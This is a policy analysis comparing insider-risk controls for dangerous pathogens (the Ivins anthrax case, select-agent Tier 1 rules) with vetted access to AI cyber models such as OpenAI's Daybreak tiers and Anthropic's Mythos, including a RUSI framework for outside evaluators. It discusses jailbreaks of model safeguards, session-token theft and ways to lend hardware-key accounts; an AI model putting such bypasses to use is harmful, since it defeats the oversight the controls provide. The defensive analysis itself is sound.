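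The absence of thefts is encouraging but limited evidence. Even if laboratories noticed every theft, a year without one among 8,902 people would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the yearly rate is below about 1 theft per 3,000 people. Laboratories might not notice if a scientist took a few cells from a vial.

### Bruce Ivins

In September and October 2001, somebody mailed letters containing anthrax spores to US news organizations and two senators. The attack infected 22 people and killed five of them. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's biodefense institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland. Ivins died of an overdose in July 2008, when prosecutors were about to charge him, so no court tested the evidence against him. The Justice Department closed the investigation in 2010 and concluded that he had acted alone.

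In July 2009, a federal judge authorized a panel of experts, mostly psychiatrists, to examine Ivins's mental health and draw lessons from it, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Amerithrax Case*. The panel found that his doctors had known much more than his employer. Ivins had sought psychiatric treatment as early as 1978, before he obtained the "secret" clearance he needed to start work at the institute in 1980. He had told mental health professionals about break-ins he committed. The Bend Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree* reports that the psychiatrist who treated him in the 1970s had not seen him for two decades but immediately wondered in 2001 whether he was behind the letters.

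The panel thought this history should have kept him from getting a clearance. It concluded that information on his "disqualifying behaviors" was "readily available in the medical record" to anyone who pursued it (Good Morning America's *2001 Anthrax Attacks Preventable*). The panel believed the attacks "could have been anticipated — and prevented" (KUNC's *Army Could Have Prevented Anthrax Attacks* (2011)).

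The Army had fainter clues, such as a 1987 form on which Ivins had put question marks beside some questions. A spokeswoman told CBS News that the Army granted him a security clearance in September 2004 and did not have to reinvestigate staff periodically until 2009. The clearance may have been a renewal. By 2004, the FBI had begun to suspect him. It is unclear whether the Army knew, or whether investigators wanted him left in place so that he would not realize they were watching him. He kept access to the strain used in the letters until November 2007, when the Army withdrew it after the FBI searched his house. The Army barred him from all its laboratories in March 2008 for not promptly reporting an accident. The FBI did not question any of his mental health providers until that July.

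Colleagues might not have helped much. Ronald Schouten, a psychiatrist on the panel, said its members "were very impressed with his capacity to 'wall-off'" parts of his life, according to The Washington Times (2011). A person who can do that may seem normal at work while telling a therapist something alarming.

The panel's claim that the attacks were preventable needs some caution. Its members studied the records of a man the government had already named as the killer, and old warning signs look clearer once people think they know the outcome. emptywheel's critical blog post *New Standard for Justice* (2011) pointed out that the panel's chair, the psychiatrist Gregory Saathoff, had consulted on the FBI investigation. The panel also did not study the many scientists with troubled histories who never harmed anyone. According to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012), none of the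 panel's members believed that a profile of a typical bioterrorist exists.

The panel's 14 recommendations included having employers examine medical records more closely and requiring staff to consent to their release as a condition of a clearance. This would have helped with Ivins if a reader of his file had recognized the danger. But a crude version, such as a rule against anyone who had ever sought psychiatric help, would exclude many others. If one in five of today's 8,902 approved people had done so, the rule would remove about 1,800. Reviewing records could also backfire. Ivins's doctors knew about the break-ins because he told them, and a scientist who expects an employer to read the file may tell doctors less or avoid treatment.

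### What the science could prove

In 2008, the FBI asked the National Research Council, the research arm of the US National Academies, to review its scientific work on the letters. The committee agreed that the letters contained the Ames strain of anthrax, which laboratories around the world had shared. When investigators grew the spores on plates, some colonies looked different because they carried mutations. The FBI had tests developed for four of these mutations and used them on Ames samples from many laboratories. The results pointed to RMR-1029, a flask of spores that Ivins's institute had kept since 1997.

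The committee found this link weaker than the Justice Department had stated. The genetic results were consistent with the flask as the source but did not prove it, partly because the same mutations might have arisen independently in another culture. The committee's chair, Alice Gast, told reporters that the evidence was consistent with the FBI's conclusions "but not as definitive as stated" (Associated Press, 2011). The FBI replied that its case also rested on traditional detective work. The committee did not review that work and took no position on whether Ivins was guilty.

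The committee found that the spores in the letters could not have come straight from the flask, which matters for insider risk whoever sent the letters. If they derived from it, somebody had taken a little as seed, grown more and purified the result. The committee could not say how long this took, and its estimates ranged from two or three days to several months. An accurate inventory of the flask would not have revealed this work. Prosecutors also pointed to door records that showed Ivins spending long evenings in his laboratory shortly before the mailings, but the records did not show what he was growing.

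### The argument over personnel reliability programs

After Ivins's death, officials considered requiring a personnel reliability program at every laboratory with select agents. The Army already had one for its own biological laboratories. Under these programs, which come from nuclear weapons work, an employer certifies that each person is fit for the job, keeps checking through supervisors, medical staff and drug tests, and removes anyone from sensitive duty as soon as a concern arises.

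One reason for continuous evaluation is that the FBI check covers only official records, and the government repeats it only every few years. A person can go through a breakdown, a bitter dispute or a foreign recruitment attempt without any of it reaching a court or police file. For most of Ivins's career, none of the statutory bars would have clearly applied to him, since seeing a psychiatrist does not count as being committed to an institution. Most known insiders became threats after they joined, so employers most need information in the years between checks.

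In 2009, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended against a formal national program. It found little evidence that such measures can identify people who will become a threat, and it worried that the burden would drive researchers away from work on select agents. A separate National Research Council committee that year put more weight on good laboratory leadership and a culture of trust and responsibility. If fewer scientists study these diseases, the public loses vaccines and tests, much as it loses software fixes when an AI developer denies cybersecurity defenders access to its model.

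The advisers were right about prediction. There has been at most one known mass attack by an insider among thousands of people over decades, which is too few cases to learn what distinguishes an attacker, and even a good test would mostly flag harmless people. But an employer can also use continuous evaluation to respond to what people do, which doesn't require predicting a crime. In March 2008, for example, the Army barred Ivins after an unreported accident.

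The evidence on whether the rules drive researchers away is mixed. The program's annual report shows that 105 organizations gave up their registration from 2015 to 2024, and that the number registered has mostly declined. The three that left in 2024 said they no longer needed the agents. If stricter personnel rules were the main cause, the share of organizations holding the most dangerous agents, where those rules apply, would probably have fallen, but it has stayed at around half. However, these figures start more than two years after the stricter rules, and they don't count students who chose an easier field.

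### The compromise for the most dangerous agents

The government adopted continuous evaluation for part of the list. A final rule in the Federal Register (2012), carrying out an order by President Obama, created a "Tier 1" for the agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and the most potential for mass casualties or other severe damage. Tier 1 includes anthrax, Ebola, plague and smallpox. In 2024, 119 of the 230 organizations had registered for Tier 1 agents.

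These organizations must assess each person's suitability before granting access and keep assessing it afterwards. They must have procedures for staff to report problems in themselves and in colleagues, give yearly briefings on insider threats, and restrict who can enter outside business hours. They also need at least three physical barriers around the agents. For smallpox, the rules require a fourth barrier, and anyone who works with the virus unescorted must have a top-secret clearance.

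The Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* gives three examples of insiders: an infiltrator who poses as a researcher, someone whom outsiders coerce or manipulate, and a legitimate worker who misuses an agent after a major life event. It encourages leaders to let people opt out of Tier 1 work and to protect those who report concerns. If Jack Teixeira's unit had offered anything similar, its members might have been less afraid that a report would cause an overreaction.

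For the first assessment, the Federal Select Agent Program recommends looking at the "whole person", including favorable information and the circumstances of past offenses. The employer may check references, work history and arrests that did not lead to conviction. For supervisors, it may also look at complaints against them, exit interviews with their former staff and how many subordinates have left. These extra checks are useful because Peter Williams, who stole exploits, was a manager, and junior employees may not speak honestly about a manager until they have left the job. After the first assessment, the employer can rely on yearly performance reviews and periodic checks of criminal records and visas.

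Credit checks, drug tests and health evaluations remain optional. The Ivins panel wanted a general release of medical records, but the Tier 1 rules don't require one, so a laboratory could follow them today and still not learn of disclosures like those Ivins made to his doctors.

The Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* advises each organization to design its own suitability program, so two laboratories may judge the same applicant differently. The government therefore relies on its trust in the organization for the part of vetting where judgment matters most.

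### How far the comparison with AI models holds

The most restricted AI models have similar numbers of users to the numbers of staff approved at laboratories. Laboratory approvals total 9,225, or about 40 per organization, counting people once for each laboratory where they are approved. Anthropic's two capped tiers allow 25 and 75 users. The US government therefore already runs records checks on the scale of 5,000 or 10,000 people.

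Running such a program would be much harder at the scale Anthropic expects. With 100,000 users and approvals that last three years, the FBI would have to make about 33,000 checks a year, roughly eight times the number of approvals the program granted in 2024. If 200,000 organizations had 25 users each, it would have to make about 1.7 million. Computers can do much of a records check, but inspections need people, and inspecting 200,000 organizations at the present rate would take 170,000 visits a year. Long waits would also do more harm, because a security team that waited from 2019 to 2024 for approval would have missed several generations of AI models.

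The two kinds of access differ most in what an insider can take away:

| | Pathogen in a laboratory | Model on the developer's servers | Copied model file |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an insider can remove | A few cells, which can grow into more | Answers, including working exploits | The whole model |
| What the records can show | Who entered and which containers moved | Which account made each request, and its content if someone stores it | Nothing after the copying |
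| What ending access achieves | Stops work in the laboratory but not on a hidden culture | Stops new requests but not the use of saved answers | Nothing |

A copied model file resembles a stolen pathogen in that ending a person's access does not recover it. When the Army ended Ivins's access in 2007, it could not have recovered any spores he had hidden at home. Hosted access is easier to control because every use of the model passes through a machine that can record or refuse it, whereas a scientist can grow bacteria without changing the freezer inventory. But this advantage depends on keeping the content of requests. Under zero data retention, a developer's records are similar to the door records at Fort Detrick, which showed when Ivins entered the laboratory but not what he did there.

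AI developers could easily copy the broad definition of access. If everyone able to open Mythos had needed approval, Anthropic or its contractor would have had to check which workers could reach the model, as well as which ones were assigned to test it. That check might have exposed the gap that the forum group used. The duty to report each departure immediately, with the reason, would also suit a developer whose partners share contractors.

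A developer would find it harder to copy the program's power over unregistered laboratories. Select agents occur in nature, and unregistered hospital laboratories sometimes find them in patients' samples. In 2024, laboratories reported 1,484 identifications in samples from patients, animals, plants and the environment. About a quarter of the reports came from unregistered laboratories. An unregistered laboratory that identifies a select agent must tell the government and then destroy the sample, transfer it to a registered laboratory, or register. Anthropic can set conditions for its own partners, but it has no such power over a rival that builds an equally capable model and offers it to everyone.

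## Approving people or organizations: OpenAI's cyber program and the US nationality order

Since February 2026, OpenAI has checked the identity of individual security workers before relaxing a model's safeguards for them, though it cannot license people as a government can. It also accepts applications from organizations on behalf of their staff. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar every foreign national from two of its models, and Anthropic responded by switching off both models for all its customers. The identity check and the nationality rule both depend on facts about individual users that developers often don't have.

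### From a small pilot to Daybreak

OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber program when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. It explained in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that its restrictions had hindered honest security work, since defenders and attackers may make the same request. Under the program, individuals could verify their identity through an automated check and get fewer refusals. Researchers who needed more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only group.

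In April, OpenAI set out to expand the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, which it had trained to refuse fewer security requests. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI said it should not "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and that it preferred objective criteria such as identity checks. At the time, Anthropic was choosing members of Project Glasswing by the importance of the software they protected. OpenAI's approach is fairer to researchers who work alone, but identity checks are objective partly because they establish who someone is, which is much simpler than establishing whether that person can be trusted.

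In August, OpenAI divided the program into two tiers under the name Daybreak, which it also uses for its other security products. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) put the number of users in September at "thousands", spread over 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces. The tiers now work roughly as follows:

| Level | Who can get it | What the model will do |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any customer | Review code, suggest repairs, help plan defenses |
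| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organizations | Also analyze malware, investigate break-ins and check that patches work |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organizations, with a few individual exceptions | Also write exploits and help with authorized attacks on a client's systems |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Red organizations with a separate approval | The same kinds of work with a newer specialized model |

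*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the levels differed in May, when they had other names. OpenAI asked its models to write an exploit for a publicly known flaw. The standard version declined and offered safer help, such as a tool to check whether a system had the flaw. The version for verified defenders wrote the exploit and a vulnerable program to try it on, but refused to attack a live website. The most permissive version prepared the attack on the live address and tested it on a local copy.

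OpenAI later measured how often its models completed advanced attack requests, such as linking several exploits or getting past a login. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red access, completed 95.0 percent of them, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model it was built on, completed 2.0 percent with Blue access and 1.5 percent without. OpenAI chose requests that Blue is not meant to allow, so the low Blue figure doesn't show that Blue is harmless. A Blue user can still find a flaw and write the exploit by other means. But a Red account is far more useful to an insider who wants the model to do all the work.

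The safeguards a Blue user faces on GPT-6 Astra can also depend on their employer. OpenAI keeps the standard safeguards for ordinary Blue users but relaxes them for those whose workspace has Red approval, so two equally skilled Blue users may get different answers.

### How an individual gets in

Individuals can apply only for Blue. They need a paid account and must first turn on Advanced Account Security, which replaces passwords with stronger ways to sign in. To do this, they register at least two sign-in methods, one of them a physical security key, and save recovery keys in case they lose them. They then go through an identity check. OpenAI warns that completing these steps does not guarantee approval, because it also considers the applicant's intended work and potential contribution to cybersecurity.

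Persona, a company that verifies identities online, runs the identity check. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, the check uses a government identity document and signals such as the condition of the user's device. The checks described in the article do not include a criminal records search like the one the FBI makes for pathogen laboratories.

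Knowing a user's legal name helps mainly after something has gone wrong. OpenAI can ban the person, not just the account, and can tell the police whom to look for. That prospect may deter some people who would misuse an anonymous account. But an identity document doesn't show whether its owner has a grudge, a debt or an offer from a foreign broker. OpenAI says on its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that it does not expect the measures to prevent all misuse.

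The check can also fail. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected Blue accounts and asked their owners to apply again. It apologized for the disruption, which some defenders had done nothing to cause. Because OpenAI had approved these users individually, it could withdraw access from only the affected accounts.

### What a hardware-backed passkey proves

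A passkey replaces the password with two related numbers, called a private key and a public key. When a user registers, the user's device creates the pair, keeps the private key and sends the public key to OpenAI. At each login, OpenAI's server sends a random message. The device signs it with the private key, usually after the user touches the device or enters a PIN, and the server uses the public key to verify the signature. The private key never crosses the internet, and a recorded signature can't be reused because each login has a different message.

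This also defeats most fake login pages. A person may not notice that a web address is slightly wrong, but the browser gives the device the actual address of the page. The device uses a separate pair of keys for each site, so a fake page cannot obtain a signature that OpenAI would accept. A password, by contrast, works for anyone who learns it, so a user can give it away by mistake or share it on purpose.

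Many people keep passkeys in a password manager that copies them to their phone and laptop, so someone who takes over the password manager may get the passkeys too. OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) originally allowed these software passkeys. From September 1, OpenAI required individual Daybreak users to have a hardware-backed passkey, which stays inside a physical key and cannot be copied. During registration, the physical key sends signed information about its model so that OpenAI can check that the device is suitable.

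Yubico (2026), which makes such keys and sells them to OpenAI's users at a discount, announced that the requirement covered all members of the program from that day. But OpenAI's rule covers only people who joined as individuals, and it gave existing users until October 1 to comply.

The physical key requirement stops password thieves and makes an account harder to lend or sell, since a seller must mail the buyer a key. But a user can register two keys and lend one while working with the other, or sign in normally and then let a friend control the computer from another country. OpenAI lets users keep other passkeys for signing in, including ones on their phones, so the protection against copying depends on whether Daybreak also asks for the physical key.

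Attackers can also steal access after the user has logged in. A browser normally stores a temporary token so that the user doesn't have to sign in for every request, and malware that copies the token may be able to act as the user. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* identifies this session theft as a weakness if OpenAI does not require the key for every request. Advanced Account Security limits the time a thief has by shortening sessions and alerting users to new logins, but it does not eliminate the risk.

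Attackers also sometimes take over an account by persuading support staff to reset the victim's login. OpenAI's support staff cannot do this for accounts with Advanced Account Security. A user who loses every sign-in method needs a saved recovery key to get back in and must wait 48 hours, which gives the real owner some time to notice an impostor. A user who has also lost the recovery keys may lose the account permanently.

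The signature shows only that someone had the key at login, so an authorized user can still misuse the model. It also does not cover what a software agent does after the user has left. For agents, OpenAI recommends a separate control in Codex, its programming tool, that reviews risky actions before the agent carries them out.

Forrester would prefer software passkeys combined with continuous checks on the user's behavior, because physical keys cost money, get lost, are hard to buy in some countries, and are hard to use for people with limited dexterity or vision. These disadvantages matter for a program meant to reach small utilities and volunteers. But Forrester's alternative would synchronize passkeys through a password manager, which would allow the copying that OpenAI wanted to prevent.

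### How an organization gets in

An organization fills in one application for its team. Any employee can start it, but an administrator must approve and submit it. Persona then asks the organization's contact to complete a "know your business" check, which establishes that the company is real, and OpenAI decides which tier the organization may have. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, the special access is off until the organization's own administrators turn it on for chosen employees or particular API projects, which are separate compartments for software that uses the model.

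OpenAI tells the organization to confirm its approved users, so OpenAI may receive a list of names. But for business customers, it can check the organization instead of each user's identity. It may therefore know a user's name without having seen their passport. The employer has presumably seen it, and OpenAI trusts the employer to decide whether that person should have the tool.

The login rules differ in the same way. In April and May, OpenAI told organizations they did not need to have each member turn on Advanced Account Security if they attested that their single sign-on was phishing-resistant. Single sign-on lets employees use their work login for many services, so their employer can end all that access by closing one account.

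It is unclear whether OpenAI still accepts this attestation. In August, OpenAI listed "legal attestations" among its controls without explaining what they covered. Its current onboarding guide doesn't mention the attestation, but requires organizations to enforce single sign-on wherever they use Red. An employee can use single sign-on with a password and a texted code, both of which a fake login page can capture. If the attestation has lapsed and no other rule has replaced it, an organization could therefore meet the requirement with a fairly weak login. Even if the attestation remains in force, OpenAI still relies on the organization's description of its own system.

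OpenAI therefore checks individual identities more carefully for Blue, the less dangerous tier, than for Red. A lone researcher must show an identity document and register a physical key to get Blue, while an employee who gets Red through an approved company may not have to do either with OpenAI. There is a reasonable case for this, because a company, unlike an individual applicant, has a reputation and money to lose, keeps personnel records, and can supervise the work. But the cases of Peter Williams and Ryan Goldberg showed that reputable employers can still have untrustworthy staff.

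OpenAI could combine the two approaches by requiring each Red user to pass an identity check and carry a security key. Advanced Account Security does not currently work with enterprise-managed accounts, so OpenAI would have to change its software or specify what the employer's login must require. It would also have to decide who may appeal when Persona rejects a long-trusted employee.

A program running unattended can't touch a physical security key, so it uses an API key, a long string of characters that works for whoever has it. Forrester points out that requiring a person to authenticate each request would break automation, but a stored credential can be stolen. OpenAI reduces the risk by tying each key to one project. For GPT-6 Cyber, it also by default accepts API requests only from approved network addresses. A key posted online then wouldn't work from a stranger's home, but an employee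 on the company network could still misuse it.

### When OpenAI cannot see the end user

The two application routes are based on the assumption that OpenAI's customer and the person using the model belong to the same organization, which is false when a company builds the model into a product and sells that product to others. In April, OpenAI warned that it might limit its most permissive models where it knew little about the user, the setting or the purpose of a request. Its examples were access through other companies' platforms and zero data retention.

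The current rules prohibit approved organizations from passing Daybreak to customers, reselling it or building it into public products. For example, a bank may use Red to test its own systems but may not offer the model to the shops whose payments it handles. Customers on Amazon's Bedrock service still need OpenAI's approval, and the models OpenAI lists for them are from the older GPT-5.6 generation.

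Security companies can avoid the ban on outside use by joining a separate partner program, whose members include Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) says that access to the model stays with the partner during its work for a customer. This resembles Anthropic's arrangement for managed services. The safeguards can include identity checks, limits on what the partner may test, logging and human oversight, "depending on the work".

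This keeps customers' employees from becoming a new group of direct users. It also gives the partner's staff access to many customers' weaknesses, so one dishonest consultant could learn about flaws at a dozen companies. By September, OpenAI's partners had announced more than 35 products and services that use the models. Partners that build products must decide how much a customer may ask for. If the customer can type freely and receive the model's full answer, the partner's formal hold on the access makes little difference.

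### The order to exclude foreign nationals

US export controls restrict the transfer of technology that could harm national security. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person counts as an export even inside the United States. A foreign engineer who studies a controlled design in California could take the knowledge home, so the company may need a license as if it had sent the design abroad. The ordinary rule doesn't treat US permanent residents as foreign persons.

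On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received an order that applied similar reasoning to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It required the company to suspend access by all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, called it the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier AI model in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

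The idea of a deemed export fits a design document better than a hosted model, because an engineer who reads a design learns how to build the product, while someone who uses Mythos receives answers and never sees the model's weights. But an answer can be a working exploit, which a foreign user could take abroad as easily as a design document.

The order did not require a general shutdown, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*. Anthropic chose one "to ensure compliance", and Amazon cut off both models for "all users in all regions" at Anthropic's request, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. eWeek's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide* says Anthropic did this because it could not separate users by nationality in real time. That reason is likely, though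 Anthropic's published statement does not give it.

A normal account contains an email address, a payment card and perhaps a location, none of which establishes citizenship. A French student in Boston can have an American card and address, and a US citizen can log in from Paris. Anthropic described Fable as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, so even a very good test of citizenship would have made many mistakes. If 10 million users were foreign nationals, a test that blocked 99.9 percent of them would still have admitted 10,000 people whom the order excluded.

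Mythos had a much smaller group of users, and their employers usually know each employee's legal basis for working in the country. Anthropic could in principle have asked each partner to remove its foreign staff. Doing so on a Friday evening would have taken time, and it would have covered only people with their own logins. Greenberg Traurig warned that foreign employees might also reach the models through internal tools and software agents that pass requests along automatically. If a US citizen at a bank in New York set up such a tool and a colleague in London used it, Anthropic's records would show a service account, which has no nationality.

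Applying the order inside Anthropic would also have been awkward. Some of its foreign employees had presumably helped build or run the models, and removing them at once could have left fewer people to watch for misuse.

### How access came back, and the dispute over the reasons

The government first restored access to Mythos for a list of more than 100 companies and institutions that it approved in late June. The Commerce Department ended the order on June 30, after 18 days, according to Digital Policy Alert.

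Anthropic could enforce a list of approved organizations with the account controls it already had. But such a list does not achieve what the original order demanded, because large American companies and universities employ many foreign nationals. To exclude them, each organization would have to check its own staff. The government had first required a test of every individual, but within weeks it chose to trust selected employers instead.

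The letter gave no details of the security concern, so most of what outsiders know about the government's reasons comes from Anthropic. The company believed that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get around Fable's safeguards. As Anthropic described it, the method was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, this turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

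Anthropic replied that it had worked with government agencies and outside testers for thousands of hours, and that none had found a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that broadly defeats the safeguards. It said that narrow jailbreaks affect every developer's models, and that nearly all new releases would stop if recalling a model over one became the general standard. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this argument, and the government may have had evidence that it did not share.

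Even so, the order does not fit the problem as Anthropic described it. A jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal, who would have kept access if Anthropic had been able to apply the order exactly. Jailbreaks also matter little for Mythos, where Anthropic relaxes safeguards for approved users. The order makes more sense if officials mainly feared that foreign governments would get the models' capabilities. A foreign spy could still borrow or buy an American's account, but would face another obstacle and a greater chance of being caught.

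### Nationality as a sign of insider risk

Nationality can matter when it gives a government power over someone. A state may threaten relatives who live within its reach, or require its citizens to hand over what they know. Microsoft limited what it sent to Chinese companies in its early-warning program because they faced legal duties of this kind. But citizenship is only a rough guide to such pressure. A naturalized American may have parents in Tehran, and an Iranian refugee in California may have no family left in Iran and strong reasons to oppose its government.

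The insiders in earlier cases don't follow a simple pattern of nationality. Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira were US citizens. Peter Williams, who sold exploits to a Russian broker, was Australian. A rule against all foreign nationals would have excluded him, but a rule against only citizens of hostile states would not have.

An illustrative calculation shows how much a nationality rule could achieve if nationality were a fairly good predictor of malice. Suppose 20,000 people use a model, 4,000 of them are foreign nationals, and two of the 20,000 are malicious. Suppose also that a foreign national is five times as likely to be malicious as a citizen.

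| Group | People | Expected malicious users |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign nationals | 4,000 | 1.1 |
| US citizens | 16,000 | 0.9 |

Excluding every foreign national would remove slightly more than half the expected problem. It would also remove about 3,999 harmless people, many of whom defend American hospitals and banks. If foreign nationals were no riskier than citizens, excluding them would remove only a fifth of the expected problem, because they make up a fifth of the users. The same large number of defenders would be lost in both cases.

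Narrower rules can address foreign pressure with fewer drawbacks. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI planned to restrict access for high-risk entities and in high-risk jurisdictions, and Daybreak is unavailable in some regions. These rules depend on a person's employer and place of work, which a developer can check more easily than citizenship. They would still miss a person under pressure who works for an ordinary company in Chicago. An employer might find out about that pressure if it gave staff a safe way to report threats to their families.

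### What each test required the developer to know

OpenAI could run its program because it asked for different facts from different applicants and left employers to judge their own staff. The June order made one fact about every user decisive:

| Route | What the developer needs to know about each user | Where it gets this |
|---|---|---|
| Individual Daybreak application | Legal identity, adulthood, possession of a physical key | The user, through Persona's check and the key's registration |
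| Organization's Daybreak application | Which accounts or projects have access | The organization's administrators |
| Work by a Daybreak partner for a client | Which of the partner's accounts use the model | The partner |
| The June order | Nationality, including that of people who use the model through a tool | No complete source |

OpenAI's identity checks would not have solved Anthropic's problem. A driver's license proves a name and date of birth but not nationality, since American states also issue licenses to foreigners. A passport shows nationality, but a dual national can choose which passport to present. If OpenAI had received the same order, it might have been able to keep serving individuals who had shown a US passport, but it would have had to ask everyone else for more evidence. It might have had no identity documents for employees of approved organizations.

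An employer could tell the developer whether each user is a US citizen without sending copies of passports. With single sign-on, the employer's system sends the developer a message at each login, and that message can include a field for US citizenship. The developer could then refuse individual users without disconnecting the rest of the organization. The developer would still depend on the employer to fill in the field correctly, and a request from a shared tool would need to identify the person who started it.

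## Limiting what each user can reach: access for outside evaluators and defenders

A developer that knows who each user is must still decide how much of the model that person can reach. This is hardest with outside evaluators, the companies and researchers who test models for dangerous abilities. To test well, they may need an unreleased model, a version without safeguards, or a view of the model's internal workings. They can also be a route for leaks, since the forum group reportedly gained access to Mythos through a contractor's evaluator.

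### The RUSI framework for outside evaluators

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense and security think tank, set up a taskforce on how developers could give evaluators this kind of access safely. The taskforce's paper, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), draws on three online workshops held in late 2025 and on the views of 39 experts, including evaluators, security specialists and staff of AI developers. Google supported the project, which matters because developers have commercial reasons to share less than evaluators want, though the paper states that its views are not necessarily Google's.

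The framework has three levels of access. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send requests and read the answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model assigned to each possible next word, and may let the evaluator fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples. White-box access gives the evaluator everything, including the weights and the training data.

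Hurel and colleagues then set more specific types of access against seven categories of risk in a matrix. In its first row, the evaluator works only with the model's outputs:

| Risk | What happens | Rating in the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone obtains a working copy, by taking the weights or by training an imitation on the model's answers | Medium |
| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about how the developer built the model to build a similar one | Low |
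| Model manipulation | Someone alters the model itself, for instance by adding a hidden backdoor | Not applicable |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | Someone gets around the safeguards without changing the model | High |
| Accidental exposure | Someone reveals sensitive information by mistake | Low |
| Credential compromise | Someone gets hold of an evaluator's login | Medium |
| Access persistence | Access continues after the approved period | Medium |

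Another column covers weaponization, which means using the model's abilities to cause real harm. Hurel and colleagues treat it as an outcome of the other risks and rate it medium here. A high rating means an attack would be much harder without this type of access. Medium means the access clearly helps but is not the main route, and low means it contributes little.

Suppose an evaluation company has two weeks to find out whether users could defeat the safeguards on an unreleased model. Its testers need to send requests and see which ones the model refuses, so they belong in this row. The high rating for jailbreaks is unavoidable, because finding jailbreaks is the assignment. A tester who finds one can report it, keep it or sell it. The proposed controls include the following:

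| Risk | Technical | Procedural | Contractual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Watermarks in the model's output | Staff screening, limits on use, review of session logs | Protection of intellectual property, destruction of data |
| Capability reconstruction | An interface limited to the agreed test | Need-to-know approval, review of query patterns | A ban on logging answers in order to imitate the model |
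| Jailbreak | Isolated fine-tuning, limited access to parts of the training process | A time limit on testing, agreed steps for disclosure | A duty to disclose findings responsibly |
| Weaponization | Access in tiers, by clearance or by task | Vetting of the evaluator | A duty to report dangerous abilities within a set number of hours |
| Accidental exposure | Secure environments for handling data | Training, rules for unexpected discoveries | A duty to report incidents |
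| Credential compromise | Multifactor login, hardware keys | Monitoring for unusual activity | A security assessment before access begins |
| Access persistence | Credentials that expire automatically | Regular checks, a checklist for departures | An end date |

The technical controls are weakest for jailbreaks, which have the highest rating. Both controls restrict training, which testers who only send requests have no access to anyway. That leaves the developer with a deadline, a reporting procedure and a contract, all of which depend on the testers being honest about what they found. Session logs, listed as a control against theft, would help here too, because the developer could check whether every jailbreak that worked in the logs also appears in the company's report.

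The ratings are expert judgments informed by research and reported incidents, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. Because they are not measured rates, adding them up would not show how much risk an evaluator brings. Parts of the paper are also hard to reconcile. It describes stolen credentials as a danger for every type of access, but the matrix does not rate them for tools and network connections, which can include login tokens. The list of controls has no entry for model manipulation, although Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model's internals the riskiest type of access.

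Hurel and colleagues also give insiders less attention than outsiders, listing them among the main threats for only two categories, reconstruction and manipulation. They classify the LLaMA leak as an accidental exposure, which is accurate from Meta's side, although the person who posted the files did so deliberately.

The matrix is most useful for showing how risks change when an evaluator asks for more access. If the company in the example also wants to read the model's weights, the rating for theft rises from medium to high and the rating for accidental exposure from low to high, because either could give unauthorized people a permanent copy. The developer might then agree but keep the weights in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer where evaluators can run tests but can't take the weights away.

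### Promote, manage or deny

A 2025 proposal for giving defenders differential access describes three options for developers. They can promote access to low-risk abilities, for instance by releasing a model openly or offering discounts to utilities. They can manage access to riskier abilities through identity checks and access tiers. They can also deny access by default, with a few exceptions, to the most dangerous abilities, such as those that would let a small criminal group attack with the capability of a state.

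Developers would grade a model's hacking skills in each area from 0 (none) to 6 (those of a well-resourced state) and use the highest score. They would also consider how securely each defender can use the model and how much society depends on that defender. In the sample tiers, large software and security companies get the fewest restrictions, partly because their own security is good. Good security is a sensible criterion for choosing organizations, but it does not rule out a malicious insider such as Peter Williams at Trenchant, which had an air-gapped network. The proposal also notes that tiers can widen the gap between rich and poor defenders, since a small water company will find it harder to qualify.

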